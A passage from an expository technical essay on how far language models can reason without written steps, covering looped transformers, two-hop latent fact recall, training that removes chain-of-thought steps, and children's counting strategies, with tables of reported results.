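### Running the same layers again

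A looped transformer passes the output of its last layer back to the first and runs through the stack again before it answers. This adds computation and depth but no weights. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) built such a model from Ouro-1.4B, a 24-layer language model with 1.4 billion weights that its developers had pretrained to loop four times. Their model chooses between listed options and writes no text. They trained it to give a usable answer after every loop, up to eight, so they could compare the same model at different depths.

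One of their tests uses chains of statements about who is lying. For example, suppose Omar is honest, Bert says Omar is truthful, and Ben says Bert is a liar. Bert is telling the truth, so Ben is lying. The answer depends only on whether the number of accusations in the chain is odd or even, which a shallow circuit could compute. But each puzzle also includes as many irrelevant steps as relevant ones, so the model has to follow the names to know which statements to count.

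In the other test, five people swap objects in pairs, and the question is who ends up with a particular object. This resembles the shuffles of five objects, except that the model only has to track one of them.

Gan and colleagues trained SanSi on puzzles of up to eight steps and tested it on up to 16. They counted it as able to handle a given number of steps if it got at least 75% right at every length up to that number. On the liar chains, SanSi handled 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, or roughly three more statements per loop. On the swaps, it handled 2 steps after one loop and 9 after eight. On both tasks, it reached lengths that it had not seen in training.

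Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many weights but no loops, didn't get as far. After the same training, it handled up to three steps on both tasks. After four times as much training, it handled five on the liar chains but was still at chance (51.5%) on chains of 9 to 16 steps. SanSi got 72.6% of these long chains right with eight loops and 49.9% with one. Jev, a commercial one-pass model not trained on these puzzles, fell from 100% on one-step chains to 62.5% on three-step chains and was at chance from six steps on.

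Looping also helped on a broad set of 10,027 test questions. SanSi scored 72.0%, and a model of the same shape without loops scored 58.4%. The gain was only 3.1 points on simple classification but 15.1 on multi-step reasoning. The second and third loops gave 88% of the improvement from the first loop to the eighth, and eight loops took 7.7 times the computing time of one.

Adding a loop to a model that hadn't been pretrained with loops did not improve it. SanSi got worse when it ran for more loops than it had trained with, falling to 70.1% on the broad test after 16. In practice, then, you can't simply add loops for longer problems. This matters for the theory too, because eight loops of 24 layers are still a circuit of fixed depth and, as He and colleagues point out, looping gets past the limits of fixed depth only if the number of loops grows with the length of the problem.

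The same condition applies to Coconut, a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model runs all its layers, then feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. This state can hold far more information than a token, so the model may need fewer steps. But on a serial task, the number of steps still has to grow with the problem, and people can't read the intermediate results as text.

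### How deep is GPT-6 Astra?

The strongest model for direct answers may already use loops. The newsletter Latent.Space called GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", which would mean that it is deeper than its number of separate layers suggests. OpenAI has responded to such reports by saying that the model's depth is within twice that of GPT-4, its 2023 flagship.

Even doubling the number of loops or layers could help considerably. In SanSi, twice as many loops let the model follow about twice as many statements, and in the small networks of He and colleagues, twice as many layers extended the reach almost fourfold. But these are small models trained on a single kind of puzzle, and Astra improved only slightly on Sudoku, where extra depth should help.

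## Can a model combine two remembered facts without writing the first down?

Researchers call a question "two-hop" if answering it takes one fact to look up a second. For example, "Which element's atomic number is Leonhard Euler's age at death?" requires recalling that Euler died at 76 and that element 76 is osmium. A model can easily answer this if it writes down "76" first. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 96.8% of questions that chain two to four facts when it reasons in writing. Models are much less reliable when they answer directly, although they have improved quickly since 2025.

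### Two lookups in the right order

A transformer seems to store a fact mostly in the neurons of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a 32-layer model stores Euler's age at death, 76, around layer 10 and the name of element 76, osmium, around layer 20. The model can then get from Euler to osmium in one pass, because it has the 76 before it reaches layer 20. If the two facts are stored in the opposite order, the model gets the 76 only around layer 20, after the layers that could have turned it into osmium. It would still answer each question correctly on its own, and it would answer the combined question if it wrote the 76 down first.

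Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if models spread their facts evenly over the layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. If layer order were the only obstacle, direct answers should be right about 50% of the time, or more often if the model stores some facts in several places. A much lower score means something else is also going wrong.

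### Looking for the 76

Researchers can't tell from a right answer whether the model worked out the 76 on the way, so they look for traces of it inside the network. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for such traces in three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using 45,595 questions of 52 kinds. In one question, the model must name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula.

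The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into scores for possible next tokens. They compared the score for "Stevie" with its score when the question named "Thriller" instead. At the best layer, the score was higher for the right song in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent test for the Euler question would replace Euler with Gauss, who died at 77, and check whether the trace of 76 gets weaker.

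To test the second lookup, the researchers slightly changed the model's internal state to strengthen the trace of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the answer moved closer to the one the model gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest. Larger models were better at finding the singer but no better at using the result. Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

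These percentages count how often a score rose, regardless of how much. They are also averages, and results differed widely between kinds of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, each test succeeded in more than 80% of cases for all three models.

### When the 76 comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where the two lookups happen. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each of six models, they compared questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. To read an internal state, they inserted it into a prompt made up of short descriptions of well-known things and let the model describe what the state represented.

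On average, the middle result appeared in the lower layers, at the end of the words that describe it ("Euler's age at death" in the Euler question). The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. In Llama 3 8B, the middle result first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, information also moved to the last token earlier, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2, possibly before the model had finished the first lookup.

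To test this explanation, the researchers recorded an internal state from a later layer, then ran the same question again with that state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. They call this back-patching. If the 76 appeared only at layer 20, moving it back to layer 5 would let it pass through the layers that store the fact that element 76 is osmium. The table gives the average layer at which the middle result became readable and the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct. The share is a range because they tried back-patching at two tokens.

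| Model | Layers in the model | Middle result readable, right answers | Middle result readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62–63% |

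In many of these failures, the model had the knowledge it needed and could use it when it got a second run through the same layers. But a wrong answer counted as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, so luck may have inflated the percentages.

Lateness also can't be the whole explanation. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the middle result appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes, yet back-patching worked very well in Pythia 6.9B. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which summarises this research, models often retrieve the middle result correctly but the higher layers don't use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether models split such questions in two or store the combined relation directly.

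### Learning to combine facts by very long training

All these models had learned their facts from ordinary text, so it is hard to know what they had seen. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts and many questions that combined two of them. They held back other combinations of the same facts for testing.

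After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new combinations rose to almost 100%. This late jump in accuracy is called grokking, and Dziri and colleagues looked for it in multiplication but did not find it.

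Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much the network has to store. The training data had 7.2 combinations for each fact, or about 270,000 in all, and a network that memorises them needs an entry for each. A network that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each fact, or about 80,000 entries. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also penalises large weights, which slowly shifts the network towards the more compact method. With 18 combinations per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more facts at the same ratio did not have this effect.

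The network never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own. The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of all the training combinations, and accuracy on questions that combined these facts was still zero after 2 million steps. The first five layers looked up the first fact and the later layers looked up the second. The later layers therefore needed their own copies of the facts, but training did not lead the network to copy a fact that it never had to look up second. Such a network might store "element 76 is osmium" in its early layers, where it is useful for a simple question, but not in its later layers, which receive the 76 from the Euler question.

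Questions that compare two facts don't have this problem. To decide whether Euler or Gauss lived longer, a network can look up both ages at once in the same layers and then compare them. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on such comparisons, it also needed very long training, but it then succeeded on facts it had never compared before. For two-hop questions, they improved accuracy on facts that had appeared in training only individually by making layers share weights, much as a looped transformer does.

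### Teaching the two facts separately

Balesni and colleagues ran a similar test on full-sized language models. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on them, with each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

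The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, all four did no better than chance on the 243 new combinations. Llama and Qwen also had about the same loss on the right answers as on randomly chosen ones, so they weren't favouring the right city.

The researchers then tried to remove the obstacle of layer order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower 12 layers on the facts about spouses, then only the next 12 on the facts about birthplaces, and then all 32 on the combined questions. Direct answers stayed close to chance, so having the facts in the right order wasn't enough. In another attempt, they added a loss that trained layer 10 to represent the middle result, here Hay. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

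The result changed when one of the facts came from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favourite language, which the model could answer by combining the invented fact with what it already knew about Scala. It got the invented facts right more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions directly, a little under a third of what its knowledge would allow. The people were fictional, so no text could have contained the combined answers. By analogy, a model that learns that a fictional person died at 76 should sometimes be able to name the element whose atomic number is that person's age at death, because it already knows that element 76 is osmium.

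Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because the middle result has two roles. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce the name "Hay" in its late layers. Learning where Hay was born teaches it what to do when it reads the name in its early layers. To answer directly, the model has to use the form it learned for producing the name where it needs the form it learned for reading it. This doesn't explain why a real middle result works better, which they say they find surprising.

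Wang and colleagues' results suggest one reason. Their network failed on facts it had never used as the second step, and the 243 new chains were also made of such facts. Scala appears in many pretraining texts, and some of them probably required the model to recall something about the language after working out that Scala was meant. Facts from pretraining may therefore already be available in the upper layers. But Balesni and colleagues deliberately put their invented facts about birthplaces in higher layers, and that didn't help, so this can't be the full answer.

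### When the facts are already in the text

Llama 3 8B could also answer directly, without fine-tuning, when the prompt contained the facts mixed with ten unrelated chains. The model still has to follow two links, but it doesn't have to find either fact in its weights. Attention can read the prompt at any layer, so it no longer matters where the model stores what it knows.

Putting both facts in the same fine-tuning document also helped, but this may be a weaker form of combination. Russ and Showing then appear in the same text, so the model can learn to link them directly, without using Hay.

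Language models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting statements. They trained a three-layer transformer on such problems, and it guessed among the distractions for a long time before its accuracy suddenly rose to 100%.

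Newer models do much better. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a full table of possible answers for each lookup and repeated the problem and tables, it followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100% on a lookup test with up to ten links. That test is one of a group on abstract reasoning, so it probably also supplies its facts in the prompt.

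### Has the model already read the answer?

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts if its training text contains the answer. For example, a model asked to name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" may answer Yoko Ono because her name often appears near the song's title, without identifying John Lennon. Balesni and colleagues conclude from earlier work that such shortcuts could explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions about real facts. Tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found real two-step paths alongside these shortcuts.

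Researchers have tried to rule out shortcuts in several ways. Biran and colleagues dropped a question if the model gave the same answer when they removed part of it. For example, they dropped "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" if the model also answered Yoko Ono to "the spouse of Imagine". Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. One such pair is Scarlett Johansson and the United States, which hosted the Olympics in the year she was born. Neither method can guarantee that no shortcuts remain, because a model's full training text is hard to search.

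Invented facts rule out memorised answers, but the difference between the Showing and Scala experiments suggests that they can make models look less capable than they are. Greenblatt instead combined unrelated real facts. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Few people can have written about both facts together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Greenblatt also made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

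### Two, three and four facts in recent models

On these questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right when two facts were needed and 3.9% when three were needed. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, got 17% and 5%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. Filler tokens raised Gemini's scores to 60% and 34%, and Opus 4's to 31% and 7%. No model did clearly better than chance on questions that needed four facts. Missing knowledge can't explain the failures of a model like Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the single facts.

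Gemini's scores without filler are close to what we would expect if facts were stored in random order. Two facts would then be in the right order half the time, three facts one time in six (17%), and four facts one time in 24 (4%). This may be a coincidence, since other models score much lower and models probably store some facts more than once.

The Gemini scores are also less certain than the others, because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it, allowed at most 20 tokens and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

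In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and set up two questions on the forecasting site Manifold. Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on both. The easier question asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, and each model got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 got it wrong all 128 times. Gemini got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

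The two questions differ in how many steps must happen in order. A model can look up uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at the same time and then add them, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. On a larger set of such questions, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right, but only 7.3% of the answers when it had to name the element with that atomic number. Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

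Models seem to learn this skill late in large-scale pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares language model designs on questions about people's birth years. Every model answered at least 99% of the one-step questions correctly when the prompt contained no unrelated text. On the two-step questions, most models were close to guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. According to the paper, larger models with more training data may do better.

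Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found that GPT-6 Astra does much better. He wrote 24 questions himself, so he could be confident that the model hadn't seen them in training, and asked each at least 20 times. The model had to reply at once, and OpenAI's records showed no hidden reasoning. Four of the questions form a series in which each adds a step to the one before. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number.

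| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 30% | 100% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. He calls the study unsystematic, and Astra may have skipped some steps. For example, it may link Ulm to the Danube so closely that connecting them hardly counts as a separate step, which would explain why accuracy barely changed between the second and third rows.

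He suspects that Astra gained so much because it runs some layers more than once. On a second run, the 76 could reach the lower layers that store osmium, as it did artificially with back-patching and through shared weights in Wang and colleagues' network. This could help even if the total depth grew very little. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) reports that Astra's range on its tests of sequential reasoning is about seven times GPT-4's, although OpenAI says Astra is at most twice as deep. But on some long, simple tests, Astra seems to have relied partly on statistical tricks instead of following every step, so the sevenfold figure may overstate the gain.

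## Can the steps be taught first and then taken away?

For some tasks, the steps can be taught first and then taken away. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, to multiply with written steps, then deleted the steps from its training data a few tokens at a time. By the end, it could multiply two nine-digit numbers directly with 99% accuracy, while the same model trained on answers alone had failed at five digits. The method worked less well on school word problems, where Mistral 7B recovered a little under half of the accuracy that written steps add.

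### Taking the working for 12 × 34 apart

The school method splits 12 × 34 into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. Deng and colleagues write all numbers with the units first, so the question becomes 21 × 43, the working becomes 84 + 063, and the answer becomes 804. Training starts with the full working. Each later stage removes one more token from the start of the working and trains the model further on the shortened examples.

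| Stage | Question | Working still shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 2 the 48 is gone, so the network has to compute it in its layers, but it still writes the 360 and can read it back. From stage 4 the 360 starts to disappear too. The deletions follow a fixed schedule, whether or not the network has learned the previous stage.

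If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the working, the loss after s deletions is

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

With s = 0, this is ordinary training with written steps. With s = m, the loss and data are exactly those of answer-only training, so the two methods differ only in the weights from which the last stage starts. This fits the experiments in which a small network could multiply but answer-only training never reached the right weights.

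Deng and colleagues remove the intermediate steps slowly, deleting eight tokens in each pass through 808,000 training multiplication problems, or one token about every 3,150 weight updates. The steps for a four-digit multiplication have 46 tokens and are gone after six passes, while those for a nine-digit multiplication have 246 tokens and take 31 passes to remove.

### Why training collapses, and what prevents it

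Each deletion changes the loss abruptly. AdamW, the usual rule for updating weights, sets the size of each weight's update using a running record of how large its recent gradients were. After a deletion, that record is based on the old loss, so Deng and colleagues erase it every time.

A model that fits the current training examples perfectly has never seen examples with one more token removed, so its loss jumps when they appear. To reduce this jump, the researchers use what they call removal smoothing, randomly deleting a few extra tokens from a small share of examples. The probability of o extra deletions is proportional to e⁻⁴ᵒ, so 98% of examples lose no extra tokens.

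They tested both fixes on seven-digit products by leaving out one at a time. Without smoothing, accuracy dropped to zero after about 50 deletions and did not recover. Without erasing the record, the same happened after about 100. Even with both fixes, accuracy briefly fell to zero during training. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of eight also failed.

Deleting the working from the end also did much worse than deleting it from the beginning. The last tokens depend on all the earlier ones, so if they are deleted first, the network has to compute them in the few positions between the remaining working and the answer. Deng and colleagues suspect that early steps are easier to internalize because the network can spread their computation over all the tokens of the question.

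The outcome still depends partly on the random seed. Of two otherwise identical training runs on nine-digit products, one solved the task after losing all its steps and the other did not. The 99% is therefore better read as a result the method can reach, but not reliably.

### Products and word problems

The table shows GPT-2 Small's accuracy at multiplying two numbers of equal length. Deng and colleagues trained each model on only one length, so the table doesn't show how a model would do on other lengths.

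| Digits in each number | With written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps taught, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Longer products should be harder, so the higher score at nine digits than at five or seven probably also reflects variation between runs. On nine-digit products, the direct model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its steps.

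Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of intermediate steps because a network can do most of that work in parallel, and it makes a new forward pass for each digit of the answer.

On word problems these advantages mostly disappear, because the answer is usually a single token. Deng and colleagues used an enlarged version of GSM8K with 378,000 training problems, most of them generated by GPT-4. The written steps were typically short, around 20 tokens. The last column below gives the share of the gap between answer-only training and written steps that the method closed.

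| Model | With written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps taught, then removed | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

Phi-3 was the best of the four with written steps but gained almost nothing from having them removed. Deng and colleagues don't explain why. They point out that Mistral's 51% beats the 44% GPT-4 got when told to answer directly, but GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt, while Mistral had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems.

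The method can also remove only some of the steps. GPT-2 Small could not learn 11-digit multiplication with all the steps removed, but with some removed it was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as the version that wrote out every step.

### An earlier version with a teacher

Deng, Prasad and colleagues introduced implicit chain of thought in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Their method used three networks. A teacher learned to solve problems with written steps. A student learned to answer from a selection of the teacher's internal states, without reading the steps. An emulator then learned to predict those states from the question alone, so the teacher was no longer needed. They then trained the emulator and the student together on answers.

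The teacher's states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token of the working. The researchers took one state per layer along the diagonal, so deeper layers of the emulator had to predict states from later in the working. On four-digit products, the diagonal states gave 100% validation accuracy, compared with 29.9% for the first token's states.

Word problems were also difficult because they can have several correct workings. A teacher might add 30 history books and 25 literature books as 30 + 25 or as 25 + 30. An emulator that minimises its average error will predict a state halfway between the states for those two workings, matching neither. Letting the emulator choose between several candidate states raised accuracy on word problems from 11.2% to 20.2%.

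With this method, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96% of five-digit products right, but the 12-layer GPT-2 Small got only 10%. The 2023 paper suggests that GPT-2 Small may not have had enough layers for the calculation. The later method reached 95% with the same 12 layers, which shows that they were enough. One likely reason for the difference is that the emulator had to put all its reasoning into the states at a single position, whereas a network trained by gradually removing the steps can use every position in the question.

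### Silent tokens in place of the steps

Several later methods replace the steps with placeholders instead of deleting them. *Chain Of Thought Compression*, a theoretical analysis from 2026, describes a version in which one learned token replaces a whole step. The token is the same for every problem, so it can't carry an intermediate result and only gives the network a place to compute one. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025), a model learned an artificial translation task with full steps for the first tenth of training. Over the next half of training, placeholders gradually replaced the steps, starting with the earliest.

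Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DART*, dropped the gradual schedule. They trained a model on two versions of each problem at once, one with the written working and one with 20 copies of a meaningless token in its place. An additional loss pulled the model's internal state just before the answer in the second version towards the state that the working would have produced. They also added small trainable matrices to each layer to make this easier.

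They compared the result with other methods on GSM8K, using Llama 3.2 1B throughout:

| Method | Accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 58.8% | 425 ms |
| Coconut (internal states fed back in) | 50.6% | 390 ms |
| DART | 42.6% | 37 ms |
| Answers only | 32.5% | 36 ms |
| Answers only, with filler tokens | 32.1% | 37 ms |
| Steps taught, then removed | 19.0% | 36 ms |

Filler tokens alone gave no gain, and DART without the additional loss scored only 33.7%. So most of the improvement came from what the model learned about the steps. The filler tokens also contributed, since accuracy fell to 36.8% without them.

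The 19.0% for gradual removal is hard to reconcile with the results of Deng and colleagues. It is lower than the score for answer-only training and lower than the score they got with the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Jiang and colleagues took the figure from a paper by Shen and colleagues and conclude that gradual removal doesn't scale to larger models, but it worked on Mistral 7B, which is seven times the size of Llama 3.2 1B. Less careful scheduling could also explain the low score, though Phi-3's results suggest that the method works poorly on some models regardless.

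To see what the silent tokens did, Jiang and colleagues converted their final internal states into words. In one problem, the written working was 3 × 64 = 192, then 192 / 8 = 24. Four of the silent tokens converted to "192" and the other sixteen to "24". Across problems, 69.9% of the words matched the written working, or 80.1% when the answer was right. The network evidently contained the intermediate results, but this doesn't establish that it used the 192 to get the 24.

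DART beat written steps on two tasks outside mathematics. It scored 75.1% on common-sense questions, compared with 68.5% for written steps and 65.4% for answers only. On a logic task it scored 99.4%, compared with 98.8% and 94.0%. Written steps added little accuracy on either task, so there was little to lose by removing them.

### Writing fewer steps instead of none

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to leave out steps, as people who know a method well often do. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on full solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps" in each question. Then they asked the model to solve its training problems in one or two fewer steps, kept the solutions that were short enough and correct, and trained it again on those together with the full ones. They repeated this five times. In each round they also trained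 an ordinary model on the mixed data, without the instruction.

In the first round, on algebra with unfamiliar symbols, the model got only 8.1% of problems right when told to skip one step and 2.8% when told to skip two. Those few correct solutions were enough to learn from, and by the end more than 90% of its shortened solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, the model ignored the instruction at first, so the researchers had to write shortened examples for it.

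All the models stayed at least 99% accurate on problems of the sizes they had trained on. The next table shows how many steps they wrote on those problems and how accurate they were on larger ones, before and after the five rounds.

| Task | Steps written | Accuracy, larger problems | Accuracy, largest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with new symbols | 3.19 → 2.43 | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
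| Addition, up to three digits in training | 2.86 → 1.46 | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Following turns (left, right, about) | 7.01 → 6.45 | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

Skipping steps did little harm and sometimes helped on larger problems, though accuracy on longer sums stayed poor. Training for longer on only the full solutions left accuracy on those sums at zero, so the gain didn't come merely from extra training.

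Each merged step is a small direct answer that the model writes back into the text. It can handle a longer problem by writing more lines, which a model that has lost all its steps can't do.

### A proof that removal can work

Explanations of why gradual removal succeeds were largely experimental until Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved a result about it in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. They study the parity problem, where the answer is the parity of the bits at k hidden positions among n random bits. Networks learn this task far more easily from the intermediate parities than from answers alone.

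The working forms a tree. With 16 hidden bits, the first level holds the parities of eight pairs. The next holds four parities of four bits each, then two of eight bits, and finally the answer, 15 values in all. Removing the values one at a time would take 15 stages. Huang and colleagues remove a whole level at a time:

| Stage | Values the training data still shows | Values replaced by zeros |
|---|---|---|
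| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 (the answer) | 14 |

This takes log₂ k stages, and the network has one layer for each.

In the first stage, each position for a pair's parity starts by attending equally to all the input bits. The gradient is slightly stronger for the pair's two bits than for the others. A single large update, followed by rounding the weights to whole numbers, keeps those two connections and removes the rest. In the next stage, the second layer learns in the same way which two pairs to combine, using the results that the first layer now computes internally. The first layer does not change, because its gradients have become so small that rounding cancels any update.

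According to the theorem, if each stage uses slightly more than n² examples (in order of magnitude) and one weight update, the finished network answers new questions with an error that shrinks almost exponentially as n grows. This holds with probability approaching 1. The network needs only one forward pass, while writing out the parities takes a number of passes proportional to k.

The network in the proof is much simpler than a real transformer. Only its attention weights are trained, and they depend only on position. A fixed formula replaces the neurons. The proof also fixes in advance which layer writes to which positions, and prevents each position from reading others on its own level or above. These settings reveal the shape of the tree but not which input bits are hidden. The proof also requires k to be a power of two.

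An experiment with a four-layer network agreed with the theory. The 16 hidden positions were chosen from 30 bits, which gives about 145 million possible sets. The loss jumped each time a level of intermediate steps was removed, then returned to nearly zero. After 2,000 updates, the network answered every validation question correctly. Each layer attended to exactly the two values it had to combine.

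Unlike the method of Deng and colleagues, which shortens the lines, this one puts a zero in place of each removed value. The network computes the value at that position, much as models might use filler tokens. The faster schedule also relies on knowing the tree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary language model's reasoning has no such obvious levels, so someone would have to find another way to divide it into stages.

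### What removal still depends on

All these methods need worked solutions. A short program can write them for multiplication, and GPT-4 wrote most of them for the word problems, but the methods can't be used on problems that nobody knows how to solve step by step. *Sep-Latent* (2026) notes that later methods for reasoning in internal states still rely on written reasoning during training or use. Steps aren't always necessary, though. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* reached 15-digit multiplication by training on answers alone, with a changed format and shorter problems mixed in. Deng and colleagues accept this, but argue that such tricks are specific to arithmetic.

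The evidence for gradual removal comes mainly from multiplication, school word problems and artificial tasks. Deng and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test others. Training also takes longer when the written steps are longer, and in multiplication their length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. At the same rate of removal, 20-digit multiplication would take about 150 passes through the training data, if training still worked after that many deletions.

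The finished model has the same number of layers as before, so for a long enough list of dependent steps, such as the shuffles of five objects, it has the same limit as any other model that answers directly. But a failure well short of that length isn't evidence of the limit, since GPT-2 Small failed to learn five-digit multiplication in 2023 and learned it in 2024. The remaining failures, on 11-digit multiplication and half of the word problems, may also come from training.

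## How do people come to know arithmetic answers, and does the comparison hold?

Children usually work out small sums by counting before they can answer at once, much like a model trained with written steps that are later removed. Children also learn little from answers alone, and the same is true of many small networks. The comparison is weaker for how people and models produce a quick answer. Practice seems to leave people with a small table of remembered facts, and they still work through anything larger in steps. They can also spend longer on a harder sum, while a model has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes.

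### A child's path to 3 + 5

A four-year-old asked to add 3 and 5 may raise three fingers on one hand and five on the other, then count them all from 1 to 8. Later, the child may count straight from 1 to 8 without stopping at 3. Later still, the child starts from one of the numbers and counts on by the other. Starting from the larger number, 5, takes the fewest counts (6, 7, 8). Eventually the child answers 8 without visibly counting.

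Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026) filmed 207 Swiss children solving sums every six months from age four and a half to seven and a half for *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*. The table covers the children who used their fingers at least once in a session. Each cell gives the share of sums they answered with a method and, in brackets, how often that method gave the right answer.

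| Method | Age 4½ | Age 5½ | Age 6½ | Age 7½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everything | 21% (64%) | 29% (58%) | 20% (73%) | 4% (82%) |
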